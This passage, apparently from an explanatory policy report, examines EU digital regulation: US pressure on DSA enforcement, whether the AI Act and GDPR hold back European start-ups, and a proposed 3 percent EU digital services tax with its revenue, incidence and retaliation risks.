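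Later that month, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. Two others were Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who run HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called the bans unacceptable.

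In September 2026 the US Department of Justice also asked the General Court for permission to support X and Musk against the €120 million fine (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The department objects to the Commission treating Musk and the companies he controls as a single provider, because this includes companies that have nothing to do with X.

The argument could matter more than the fine. If X had an annual turnover of €2.5 billion and Musk's other companies had €12.5 billion, the highest DSA fine would be €150 million based on X alone and €900 million based on the whole group. If the court rejects the Commission's approach, an owner could limit potential fines by putting a platform in a small separate company. If the court accepts it, the Commission must still justify which companies it counts as part of the group.

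So far, American pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined X eleven days after Lutnick's visit and Google the following summer. The pressure may still have made the Commission more cautious about the size of fines or quicker to settle. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the Commission would describe its decisions as proportionate whether or not it was trying to avoid a trade dispute.

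### Do the rules single out American companies?

The American complaint has some basis. All four companies in the table are American, as were five of the first six gatekeepers in 2023; the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Andreas Schwab, the German Christian Democrat who steered the DMA through the European Parliament, said in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the largest American companies and should not include a European one just to please President Biden. After the Google fines, the White House said Trump had warned trading partners against "extortion" of American technology companies, Axios reported.

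The Commission replies that it applies the same law to everyone. Its spokesman Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens and that it enforced them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The DSA's strictest duties also apply to TikTok, the Chinese shops Temu and Shein, and the German fashion retailer Zalando, which challenged its classification in court and lost.

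The Commission has the better argument. The drafters certainly knew which companies would meet the DMA's thresholds, but the thresholds measure size, and the largest platforms in Europe are mostly American. American authorities have made similar accusations. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Many of the companies that benefit from the DMA are also American, such as Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which has fought Apple's fees for years.

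### More laws or better enforcement?

In September 2026, the EU was preparing tougher penalties and more laws despite Trump's tariff threats, and its politicians were showing little diplomatic restraint towards tech bosses allied with him, according to n-tv's *Brüssel will "obszöne Macht" der US-Tech-Milliardäre zerschlagen* (2026). On 11 November, the Commission proposed one of these laws, the Digital Fairness Act, to curb subscription traps and other manipulative designs. Some of its restrictions would protect only minors, according to Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026).

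Europe may not need more laws. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. TikTok's video recommendation system falls under at least four of these laws, with different regulators and conflicting deadlines. Enforcement also varies greatly by country. In 2024 the German data protection authorities issued 416 fines, while those in a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

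Koomen and Zenner, who advises a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, want an independent enforcer because the Commission polices American companies while also negotiating with their government. Independence would make it harder to drop a fine in exchange for a lower tariff. But Washington could still retaliate against the EU, and creating such a body would take years. Giving the existing investigators more staff and using daily penalties, which the Commission already has the legal power to impose, would be quicker.

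### Is Europe the only one?

Brazil made Musk back down faster than the EU has. In August 2024 Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked X nationwide after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and failed to appoint a legal representative. X gave in, paid its fines and was back online within six weeks. Brazil has less than half the EU's population, so a government willing to shut a service down does not need a huge market. But a court that can block a whole platform so quickly may do it by mistake, and millions of Brazilians lost access to their accounts during the block. The EU reserves such blocks for extreme cases.

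Britain, which has an even smaller market, is taking a slower route similar to the EU's. Its regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover under the Online Safety Act of 2023. In February 2026 it ordered Meta, TikTok and X to say how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies argued that this was an unprecedented burden, but the High Court ruled against them on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The ruling gives Ofcom information it needs to prove that a company has broken the safety rules, but does not yet show that Ofcom can change how the platforms work.

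China's control is much tighter. Companies must generally pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. American companies that stay in China obey the government. In April 2024, for example, Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on government orders. But China is hardly a model for Klingbeil, because it has few American online services left to regulate and its rules also serve political censorship.

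The United States, which Klingbeil treated as a possible exception, regulates frontier AI mainly through its states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Their fines are much smaller than the AI Act's, with SB 53 allowing up to $1 million per violation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so they can't avoid its law by withholding a model from Europe. Since they must already write a safety framework for California, writing a similar document for the AI Office takes little extra work.

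## Does regulation hold European AI companies back?

Some EU rules probably hold European AI companies back, especially small ones that handle personal data or sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. But regulation probably explains only a small part of Europe's technological gap with the United States. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how companies may use personal data since May 2018. The AI Act's high-risk rules have not started to apply, so nobody can measure their effects yet. Whether Klingbeil can have both regulation and strong European companies depends on which rules he means.

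### The seven chiefs and the Draghi report

On 5 May 2026, three weeks before Klingbeil's press conference, the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint opinion piece in newspapers in eight countries. In Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, they complained of "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules" and asked for "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements".

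The Reuters article *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (Sterling, 2026) described this as a call to reduce AI regulation. The EU agreed on the Digital Omnibus two days later, which supports that reading, but the seven CEOs never named the AI Act. Two of them, Christian Klein of SAP and Roland Busch of Siemens, had already called for a revision of the Act in a July 2025 interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung.

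The chiefs also devoted much of the opinion piece to calls for looser merger rules, a single European capital market and public support for large projects. Their companies have combined revenues of €417 billion, so most can easily afford lawyers. Looser merger rules would make it easier for them to buy smaller rivals. They have since formed a standing lobby group with direct access to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

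Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made a stronger case on behalf of small companies in his September 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. He wrote that the EU's stance towards technology companies "hampers innovation", and counted around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators, according to Tech Policy Press. He argued that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide not to operate in Europe. "We are killing our small businesses," he said when he presented the report, according to Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024). A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act, and the Omnibus has since delayed its high-risk rules.

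### How rules can slow a company down

The simplest way regulation could hold companies back is by adding fixed costs, which stay about the same however much a company sells. The maker of a high-risk system must document it and check its training data no matter how many customers it has. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17 percent to development costs. The 17 percent figure comes from a 2021 study of the draft law and applies to a company that has none of the required procedures in place.

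A bill of €400,000 would be 20 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that sells one high-risk hiring tool and has an assumed revenue of €2 million. For a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies, with an assumed revenue of €250 billion, the same bill would be 0.00016 percent. Even if the hyperscaler had 100 such systems and spent €4 million on each, also assumed figures, the total would be 0.16 percent of its revenue.

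The start-up's burden depends heavily on which estimate is right. If we assume the tool cost €500,000 to develop, an extra 17 percent is €85,000, or about 4 percent of revenue. A start-up can probably survive that, but a bill for 20 percent of revenue could put it out of business. Much of the cost is also one-off, so its share of revenue shrinks if the company grows. Start-ups whose products are not high-risk pay very little.

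Legal uncertainty can hurt even companies that a rule doesn't cover. They may pay for compliance they don't need, postpone a product or lose an investor. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk, but nearly a third of European AI start-ups in one study thought theirs would, according to an opinion piece by the FII Institute. Some had probably misread the law, but others may have been right, because start-ups often choose fields such as medicine and recruitment, where AI systems are more likely to count as high-risk.

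Overlapping laws add to the confusion. The maker of an AI tool that reads medical scans, for example, has to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and the rules on medical devices. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations about the standards for the AI Act, identifies double regulation, high costs and tight deadlines as obstacles, particularly for start-ups. It also reports uneven participation in the committees that write the standards. If large companies send most of the experts, the standards will probably suit them.

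A third problem is that 27 countries enforce the AI Act separately. National authorities supervise most high-risk AI, so a start-up that sells in ten countries may face ten interpretations of one requirement. A large company can more easily hire lawyers in each country. But repealing the Act would not necessarily help, since each member state could then write its own AI law.

The Act does include measures to ease the burden on small companies. They get guidance, standard templates and priority access to "sandboxes", where they can test products under a regulator's supervision, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). Their maximum fines are also much lower, because the lower of the Act's two limits applies to them instead of the higher. For most breaches, the start-up with €2 million in turnover would pay at most 3 percent of that, or €60,000.

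In a survey by The App Association, nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, and a third said they had removed or downgraded features (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The association is a trade group that gets much of its money from Apple, and companies have an incentive to blame regulators for delays. In addition, 44 percent of small American companies reported delays, so the European figure is at most 16 percentage points higher.

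### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", accepts that the gap is large but denies that digital rules are the main cause. European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73 percent, as Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, notes. Bradford blames four other things:

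- **A fragmented market.** An American start-up can sell to a whole continent in one language and under largely similar commercial rules. A European one has to adapt to different languages, taxes and consumer habits much earlier.
- **Weak capital markets.** Venture capital investment has averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States over the past decade, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.
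- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** In Germany, people who go bankrupt usually wait three years before a court cancels their remaining debts. Many Americans wait only a few months, which makes it less frightening to start a risky company.
- **Migration policy.** The EU has done less to attract foreign engineers and founders.

The timing supports Bradford, since Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, long before the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act or the AI Act. But some legal scholars argue that earlier laws already mattered. One of them, Anupam Chander, whom Bradford cites, argues that American companies benefited from weak privacy laws and from a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The EU has had a data protection law since 1995. This part of the dispute will probably stay open, because no one can test what would have happened in the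 1990s under different laws.

The two camps partly agree. Draghi and the seven chiefs also complain about scarce capital and fragmented markets, and some of that fragmentation comes from regulation, such as 27 sets of company and tax law. Bradford concedes that the GDPR burdens small companies more than large ones. They mainly disagree about how much would improve if the EU weakened its digital laws and changed nothing else.

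In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) compared research spending in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and estimated how much of the gap between the EU and the United States each factor explains. Their estimate for regulation was about 2 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. The estimates were 51 percent for fragmented capital markets, 48 percent for the mix of industries and 34 percent for public research spending. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap.

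The 2 percent does not settle the question in Bradford's favor. Tomić and Dragičević measured regulation with an OECD index of product-market barriers, which mostly covers matters such as state ownership and barriers to entry in energy, transport and the professions. It was not designed to capture the GDPR or the AI Act. Their result on research spending is more useful. The gap grew gradually, from 0.82 to 1.40 percent of GDP, and did not widen faster when the EU adopted its big digital laws. If those laws were the main cause, one would expect faster growth from that point.

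They also examined 4.7 million patent applications and found that European AI patents grew faster than American ones after the Commission proposed the AI Act. That comparison rests on 2021 alone, three years before the Act became law, and the EU was subsidising AI and chips in the same period. At most, it shows that the proposal did not immediately discourage inventors.

### Do trust and clear rules attract customers?

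Regulation might even help European companies if customers prefer products they can trust. The founder of Brighter AI, a German company that anonymises faces and number plates in video, argues for treating data protection as an opportunity (Klee (2026), in *Trust is a competitive advantage*). Brighter AI is unusual, though, because privacy law creates the demand for its product.

Bradford's main example is Apple. Since April 2021, iPhones have asked users whether an app may track them, and most users have refused. Meta expected the change to cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. So privacy can be profitable, but Apple was already one of the world's richest companies and controlled the phones, advantages that a start-up lacks.

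The argument works better for business customers. If a hospital is considering diagnostic software from an unknown company, proof that the software meets a demanding legal standard could partly make up for the company's lack of reputation. There is little sign of such an advantage among consumers. Europeans overwhelmingly use American chatbots, although Mistral has offered a European one since 2024.

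### What happened after the GDPR?

The most careful evidence on an EU digital law comes from Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who used two large commercial databases to compare venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell 26.1 percent relative to that for American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was larger for ventures that rely heavily on data (31 percent) and for early-stage deals (34 percent).

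Something else, such as the American corporate tax cut of December 2017, could have made Europe less attractive in 2018. In a newer study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) address this problem by measuring how much worse data-heavy industries did than other industries in Europe, then subtracting the same difference in the United States. This removes the effect of a tax cut that affects all industries alike.

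They found a relative decline of 19.2 percent in funding rounds that involved American investors but no European ones. This result covers a narrower set of rounds than the 26.1 percent figure, but Europe needs American investors because its own venture funds are small. American investors also became less likely to lead a funding round. One plausible reason is that an investor in California finds it harder than one in Berlin to judge whether a German start-up complies with European law.

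The evidence on apps is more dramatic but less reliable. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and new releases fell by 47.2 percent. They estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 percent.

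Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the same time. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR, much as it had before. The GDPR probably caused far less than the whole drop, but it must have caused some of it. In a survey by Janßen and her colleagues, one in seven of 650 German developers said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up.

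### What can this tell us about AI?

The GDPR studies apply directly to AI companies that use personal data, but they are a much weaker guide to the effects of the AI Act. The GDPR applies to almost every company with customers, restricts how companies earn money from advertising, and exposes even tiny firms to fines of up to €20 million. The AI Act puts most of its burden on a minority of AI systems and mainly requires tests and paperwork. It will therefore probably have a smaller effect on AI start-ups in general, though perhaps a large one on those with high-risk products.

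Investors probably do respond to the AI Act much as they did to the GDPR. Investment in ventures that sell to consumers fell after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before companies had to comply. Investors may already be reacting to the high-risk rules that apply from December 2027. If so, the Omnibus prolonged the uncertainty when it postponed the compliance costs.

Direct evidence on the AI Act is scarce. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, examined share prices around the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Companies that did a lot of business in the EU and were quickly hiring AI staff gained more than others, especially if they worked on high-risk AI. Investors apparently expected experience with EU rules to become an advantage. That would favour SAP and Siemens, and also Microsoft, which has worked under EU law for decades, over newcomers.

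Investors are still funding European AI. AI start-ups received 55 percent of European venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to Stuart Hall's *Europe's VCs and Regulators Have More in Common Than They Think*. But 38 companies received 73 percent of that money. Compliance costs might have put investors off smaller companies, but a simpler explanation is that advanced AI needs expensive computing power.

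### Which rules burden whom?

| Rule | Companies it mainly affects | Likely burden on a European start-up |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any company that handles personal data | High if the product depends on such data |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | Makers and users of AI for sensitive purposes, whatever their size | High from December 2027 |
| AI Act: basic duties for general-purpose models | Nearly all developers of such models | Moderate, and low for most companies that only build on someone else's model |
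| AI Act: systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most advanced models, mostly American | None for nearly all |
| Digital Markets Act | A few very large platforms, mostly American | None, and often a benefit |
| Digital Services Act: strictest duties | Platforms with over 45 million monthly EU users | None until it is very large |

The GDPR and the high-risk duties also apply to American companies in Europe. But an American start-up can grow at home first and pay for European compliance once it is rich, while a European one usually has to comply from its first customer. This is the strongest reason to think these rules hurt European entrants in particular.

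The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, can help European companies. It requires Apple to let app developers send customers to a cheaper payment page. Draghi also criticised the AI Act's computing threshold for advanced models, but this complaint is weaker because few start-ups could afford to train a model that exceeds it. Mistral, the main European exception, must meet some of the same duties as OpenAI and Google with far less money.

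Klingbeil could therefore push for tougher enforcement against the largest platforms and AI developers without much burden on most European start-ups. Stricter rules for high-risk AI would be harder to reconcile with his wish for strong European companies. In March he suggested fewer reporting duties and more liability, which might ease the conflict if he meant it for AI. But a start-up may go bankrupt before it can compensate the people it harmed, so lawmakers would probably have to require insurance, which is also a fixed cost.

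## Would a European digital tax work?

A European digital tax would probably raise about €5 billion a year, but little of that would come from AI. European advertisers and online sellers would pay part of the tax. António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a 3 percent tax on 21 November 2026, six months after Klingbeil had said he was open to one. The leaders discussed it the following week without reaching a deal. Any of the 27 governments can block it, and Ireland has said it will oppose the tax.

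### Why tax revenue instead of profit?

Countries normally tax a company's profit where it has a taxable presence, such as a factory, an office or a subsidiary. This worked reasonably well when a company needed shops or factories to do a lot of business in a country. But Google can sell an advertisement to a shoe shop in Munich, and show it to people in Munich, through a subsidiary in Dublin. Germany can tax the profit of Google's German offices, which mostly do supporting work, but most of the profit from the advertisement is recorded in other countries. Companies can also move profit across borders by charging their own subsidiaries to use a brand or software.

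A digital tax avoids both problems because it is based on a company's revenue from users in a country. Rudl of the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org adds in *Digitalsteuer über drei Ecken* (2026) that taxing revenue also reaches companies that hide their profits through creative accounting or forgo them temporarily to grow.

The size of digital companies' tax advantage is less clear. In 2018 the Commission said they faced an average tax rate of 9.5 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for traditional companies. Those figures came from a model of hypothetical investments, so they don't show what Google or Meta paid. Since 2024 Ireland has taxed the largest multinationals at a minimum of 15 percent instead of 12.5 percent, which has probably narrowed the gap.

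### What would a company pay?

Costa's draft, Council document ST 15692/2026, would tax groups with a worldwide turnover above €750 million and at least €50 million in digital turnover in the EU. They would pay 3 percent of their annual net turnover from online advertising, digital intermediation services (such as online marketplaces) and user data, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026).

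Suppose a large marketplace has €400 million of taxable turnover in the EU. It owes 3 percent of that, or €12 million, whether or not it makes money. If its profit margin is 10 percent, its profit is €40 million and the tax takes 30 percent of it. In general, the share of profit is the tax rate divided by the profit margin:

| Profit margin | Profit on €400 million | Digital tax | Tax as a share of profit |
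|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €160 million | €12 million | 7.5% |
| 10% | €40 million | €12 million | 30% |
| 3% | €12 million | €12 million | 100% |
| Loss | None | €12 million | Adds to the loss |

The marketplace would still owe corporate tax, which at a rate of 25 percent would be €10 million without the digital tax. If it could deduct the digital tax as a cost, as the Commission recommended in 2018, its corporate tax would fall to €7 million and its total bill would be €19 million, almost half its profit.

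This is a serious flaw in a tax that politicians mainly want to impose on Google and Meta. Both have recently had operating margins of roughly 30 to 40 percent, so 3 percent of revenue would cost them less than a tenth of their profit. A European marketplace that competes with Amazon on thin margins would lose a much larger share. The thresholds exempt small companies, but not large ones with low profits. They may also create a sudden jump in tax. If the tax applies to all digital turnover once a group reaches €50 million, as the draft seems to imply, a group with €49 million would owe nothing and one with €51 million would owe €1.53 million.

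### How much would it raise?

In *Estimated revenue projections for own resources* (2026), the European Commission estimates that an EU-wide digital tax would raise an average of €5.0 billion a year from 2028 to 2034. The estimate is based on three countries that already have such a tax. In 2024 France collected €785 million, Italy €485 million and Spain €392 million. These countries make up 37 percent of the EU's economy, so the Commission scaled their combined €1.66 billion up to the whole EU and assumed that revenue would grow as fast as national income.

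The Commission calls this estimate "very rough". It assumes that people in Poland or Sweden generate as much digital revenue, relative to the size of their economies, as people in France. It also leaves out how companies would respond to the tax, which could lower the revenue. But online advertising has usually grown faster than the economy, which could raise the revenue.

Many reports give a higher figure of €5.9 billion, which comes from an internal Commission document reported by the news site Rapporteur, according to Stanciuc's *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (2026). A 3 percent tax would need about €197 billion of taxable turnover a year to raise that much, compared with €167 billion for the lower estimate. Inflation could explain part of the difference, since the €5.0 billion is in 2025 prices. Costa expects around €5 billion, according to Rhein-Zeitung's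 *Neue EU-Digitalsteuer soll Streit um Haushalt entschärfen* (2026).

Either amount would cover only about 2 percent of Costa's proposed budget of roughly €1.8 trillion over seven years. Germany would account for the largest share of the tax, about €1.16 billion a year, if the Commission is right to divide it by consumption. American companies would pay much of that, but the money would go to the EU. Klingbeil's own budget would benefit only indirectly, if the new revenue lowered Germany's contribution.

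### Earlier attempts

The EU nearly adopted the same tax eight years ago. In March 2018 the Commission proposed a rate of 3 percent with the same two thresholds. Ireland, Sweden and Denmark opposed it, Germany hesitated, and finance ministers gave up in March 2019. France introduced its own tax later that year, followed by Italy in 2020 and Spain in 2021. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5 percent since 2020.

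Many governments saw these taxes as a stopgap. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a plan negotiated at the OECD that would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are. That would have solved the original problem without taxing revenue. But the plan needed American ratification, and on his first day back in office in January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States.

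In May 2025 Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, suggested a 10 percent levy on the revenue of large platforms. According to Rudl's *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026), the idea never got beyond a vague announcement. At that rate, the marketplace with a 10 percent profit margin would have owed its entire profit.

### How the tax returned in 2026

The European Parliament revived the idea while looking for ways to pay for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. In April it named a digital levy as a possible replacement if governments rejected other new sources of revenue, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget*. The levy would be an "own resource", meaning the money would go directly to the EU budget. Klingbeil therefore already had a European proposal he could have supported when he said in May that he was open to a digital tax.

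The governments initially ignored Parliament. On 11 June Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, presented a draft budget that did not mention a digital levy, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. Siegfried Mureșan, a Romanian conservative and Parliament's chief budget negotiator, objected in an EPP Group statement that billionaires such as Musk "profit from the Single Market without making a fair contribution in return". His group includes Merz's CDU, so anger at Musk extended beyond the left.

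On 26 June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on European countries that impose a digital services tax and said he would scrap existing trade deals, according to Euronews' *US President Donald Trump threatens 100% tariffs if Europe implements digital services tax* (2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that such taxes apply to all large companies, Stanciuc reported.

Most governments remained cautious. In September only a small group thought the digital levy was worth considering, and several had "geopolitical concerns", according to an Irish Council presidency note described in *EU countries discuss 'realistic acceptable volume' for Europe-wide taxes* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The concerns were about American retaliation.

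Most governments also disliked the Commission's alternative, the Corporate Resource for Europe (CORE). Under this July 2025 plan, every company with a net turnover above €100 million would pay a fixed sum each year, from €100,000 to €750,000 depending on its size. A company with a turnover of €400 million would pay €250,000, compared with €12 million under Costa's plan if all of its turnover were digital. CORE would have raised more overall, €6.8 billion a year, because it covered companies in every industry, including manufacturers that were already struggling.

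In October, according to a Financial Times report cited by Rudl, the Commission considered limiting CORE to very large companies. Apple, Meta and Google would have paid it, as would large companies outside the technology industry, so that the levy looked less like a tax on Americans. It would have been a disguised digital tax, and a weak one if the Commission had kept the maximum of €750,000, which is trivial for Google.

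Costa dropped CORE in November and proposed an open digital tax instead. Rudl and Mureșan both connect the new boldness with Trump's losses in the 3 November midterm elections, and Mureșan said the results had made trade threats less likely. Costa also needed money from outside national treasuries, because he was trying to avoid further budget cuts while satisfying countries that wanted to pay less. His package already cut the Commission's original plan by nearly €200 billion and slowed the repayment of EU debt, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026).

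### What did EU leaders agree on in November?

EU leaders did not adopt a digital tax at their special summit on 26 and 27 November. On the first night, von der Leyen said the tax had gathered "broad support" and that she saw good prospects for a package of new revenue sources, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Merz left Brussels early the next day, and the summit ended without a budget deal.

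Some reports make the outcome sound firmer than it was. Rudl writes that the EU countries "decided" to make a new attempt at a digital tax. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), a summary of a Politico article, says in its headline that leaders were calling Trump's bluff. But the leaders were discussing Costa's draft, and they usually treat no part of an EU budget as settled until they have agreed on all of it. Even if they approved the draft unchanged, it would mainly instruct the Commission and the Council to work on a directive and agree on it in 2027 if possible.

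Germany's position is ambiguous. Rudl cites a Politico report, based on informed sources, that Germany had recently been open to the tax after years of slowing it down. Merz has not publicly committed to it. *Merz lehnt auch neuen Vorschlag für EU-Budget ab* (2026) reported that he rejected Costa's package as too expensive the day after Costa presented it. A spokeswoman for Weimer told Rudl that his office would examine the new proposals with an open mind. Merz may be withholding his agreement to the tax to bargain for deeper budget cuts, but that is a guess.

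Klingbeil could not negotiate at the summit, because only heads of state or government do so. He would be involved later, since finance ministers decide on tax directives. His May remark could then matter more than it did at the time, provided the coalition lets him vote for the tax.

Any member state could still block the tax at several points. All of them must approve a directive that defines it. They must also unanimously approve the decision to send the money to the EU budget, and each country must then ratify that decision under its own constitution. Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reports that on 2 December Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said a tax that damages businesses' ability to compete and employ people becomes "self-defeating". Ireland hosts the European headquarters of Google, Meta and Apple and depends heavily on their corporate tax. That revenue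 would fall if the companies could deduct the new tax from their Irish profits.

A smaller group of countries could go ahead without Ireland under a procedure called enhanced cooperation, which requires at least nine members. Eleven countries, including Germany and France, got permission in 2013 to introduce a joint tax on financial transactions under the same procedure, but never adopted it. Money from a digital tax adopted by only some members would also be harder to fit into the common EU budget.

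### Who would really pay?

A company that pays a digital tax may recover the money by raising its prices. After France introduced its tax, Amazon increased its fees for sellers there by 3 percent in October 2019. A typical commission rose from 15 percent to 15.45 percent, so a merchant who sold a €100 product paid Amazon 45 cents more. In 2021 Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertisements shown in France and Spain.

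CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, uses such increases as an argument against Costa's plan. In its press release *Digital Services Tax* (Peters, 2026), the group's head, Daniel Friedlaender, says that "European sellers, app developers, and advertisers" end up paying.

The best-known study on this side is a 2019 report on the French tax that CCIA paid the consultancy Deloitte to write. Deloitte estimated that consumers would bear about 55 percent of the cost, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the large digital companies only 5 percent. It made this forecast before the tax began, and the results depend on its assumptions about how easily platforms can raise prices.

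Share prices suggest that the companies would bear more than that. Researchers at ZEW, a mostly publicly funded economics institute in Mannheim, studied how stocks moved around the Commission's 2018 proposal. Shares of companies likely to pay the tax fell by about 0.7 percentage points more than otherwise expected. If the companies could pass on 95 percent of the cost, their owners would have had little reason to sell. But investors may also have feared stricter regulation in general, so the fall doesn't show exactly how the cost would be split.

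A surcharge can also exaggerate how much customers pay. Google sells most advertisements by auction. A shop willing to pay €1 for a click can lower its bid to 98 cents if it knows that Google will add 2 percent. If all bidders do this, Google itself ends up paying for the surcharge. A merchant on Amazon cannot bid down the commission, and can only raise prices, accept less profit or leave.

European businesses would therefore probably pay a substantial part of the tax, and probably more of it on marketplaces than in advertising. The amounts would be modest for most of them. Even if Google passed on the full 3 percent, a shop that spends €100,000 a year on Google ads would pay €3,000 more.

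### Objections and American retaliation

CCIA also calls the tax discriminatory in practice because its thresholds would mostly affect American companies. But it says in the same press release that the tax would capture many European companies, including retailers and media groups that rely on advertising. That weakens the charge of discrimination, though both claims can be true. Christoph Trautvetter of Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a German group that campaigns for fairer taxes, told Rudl that the tax is an important step against the "unfair tax advantage" of digital companies. On that view, American companies would pay most because they earn most of the money.

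The lobby group's warning about double taxation is more convincing. The proposal does not stop France, Italy and Spain from keeping their own taxes. A company could then pay 6 percent of its French revenue in combined digital taxes, which would be 60 percent of its profit there if its margin were 10 percent. The directive could solve this by making countries replace their national taxes or deduct one tax from the other. But France would then give up €785 million a year to the EU budget, which President Macron may find harder to accept than the levy itself.

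Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also rejects the tax in *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026). Its members include German branches of American companies. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the tax the wrong path and a burden on Europe's competitiveness. CCIA argues that the tax would encourage companies to invest and build elsewhere. This argument is unconvincing for the largest platforms, because the tax depends on where their users are. Google would owe the same amount on German advertisements whether it built its next data centre in Frankfurt or in Texas. The concern is more plausible for European marketplaces and media groups, which would have less money to invest.

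Retaliation is the biggest risk. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, roughly a hundred times what the tax would raise in a year. If a 100 percent tariff shut out even a small part of those exports, German carmakers and machine builders could lose more than the EU gained from the tax. Sweden's Europe minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, doubts that new taxes are worth it even without a trade war, saying "It's money taken from somewhere else."

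Trump's threats have worked before, though not always. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. During Trump's first term, the United States announced tariffs on French handbags and cosmetics over France's digital tax, then suspended them before they took effect. France postponed collection for most of 2020 but kept the tax. France, Italy and Spain were still charging digital taxes in November 2026, five months after the latest threat.

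Trump also has less freedom to impose tariffs than he did in 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them. He could still use another trade law, Section 301, but it requires an investigation first, which would give the EU time to negotiate. The EU's much larger market also lets it retaliate more effectively than Canada could. It would still be reckless to assume that he is bluffing, particularly as the midterms did not take away his power over trade.

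### Would the tax apply to AI?

Most AI revenue would probably escape Costa's tax. The tax covers money from advertising, intermediation and user data, whereas AI companies mostly sell access to their own models. Costa's draft roughly follows the 2018 proposal, which generally excluded companies that supply their own digital content to paying users. The directive will have to settle the details, but the likely result is this:

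| AI company's revenue | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | Probably not |
| Fees from businesses that build products on a model | Probably not |
| Advertisements next to chatbot answers | Yes |
| Commission on purchases from other shops through a chatbot | Probably |
| Sale of data about users | Yes |
| Use of conversations to train the company's own models | Probably not, as nobody pays for the data |

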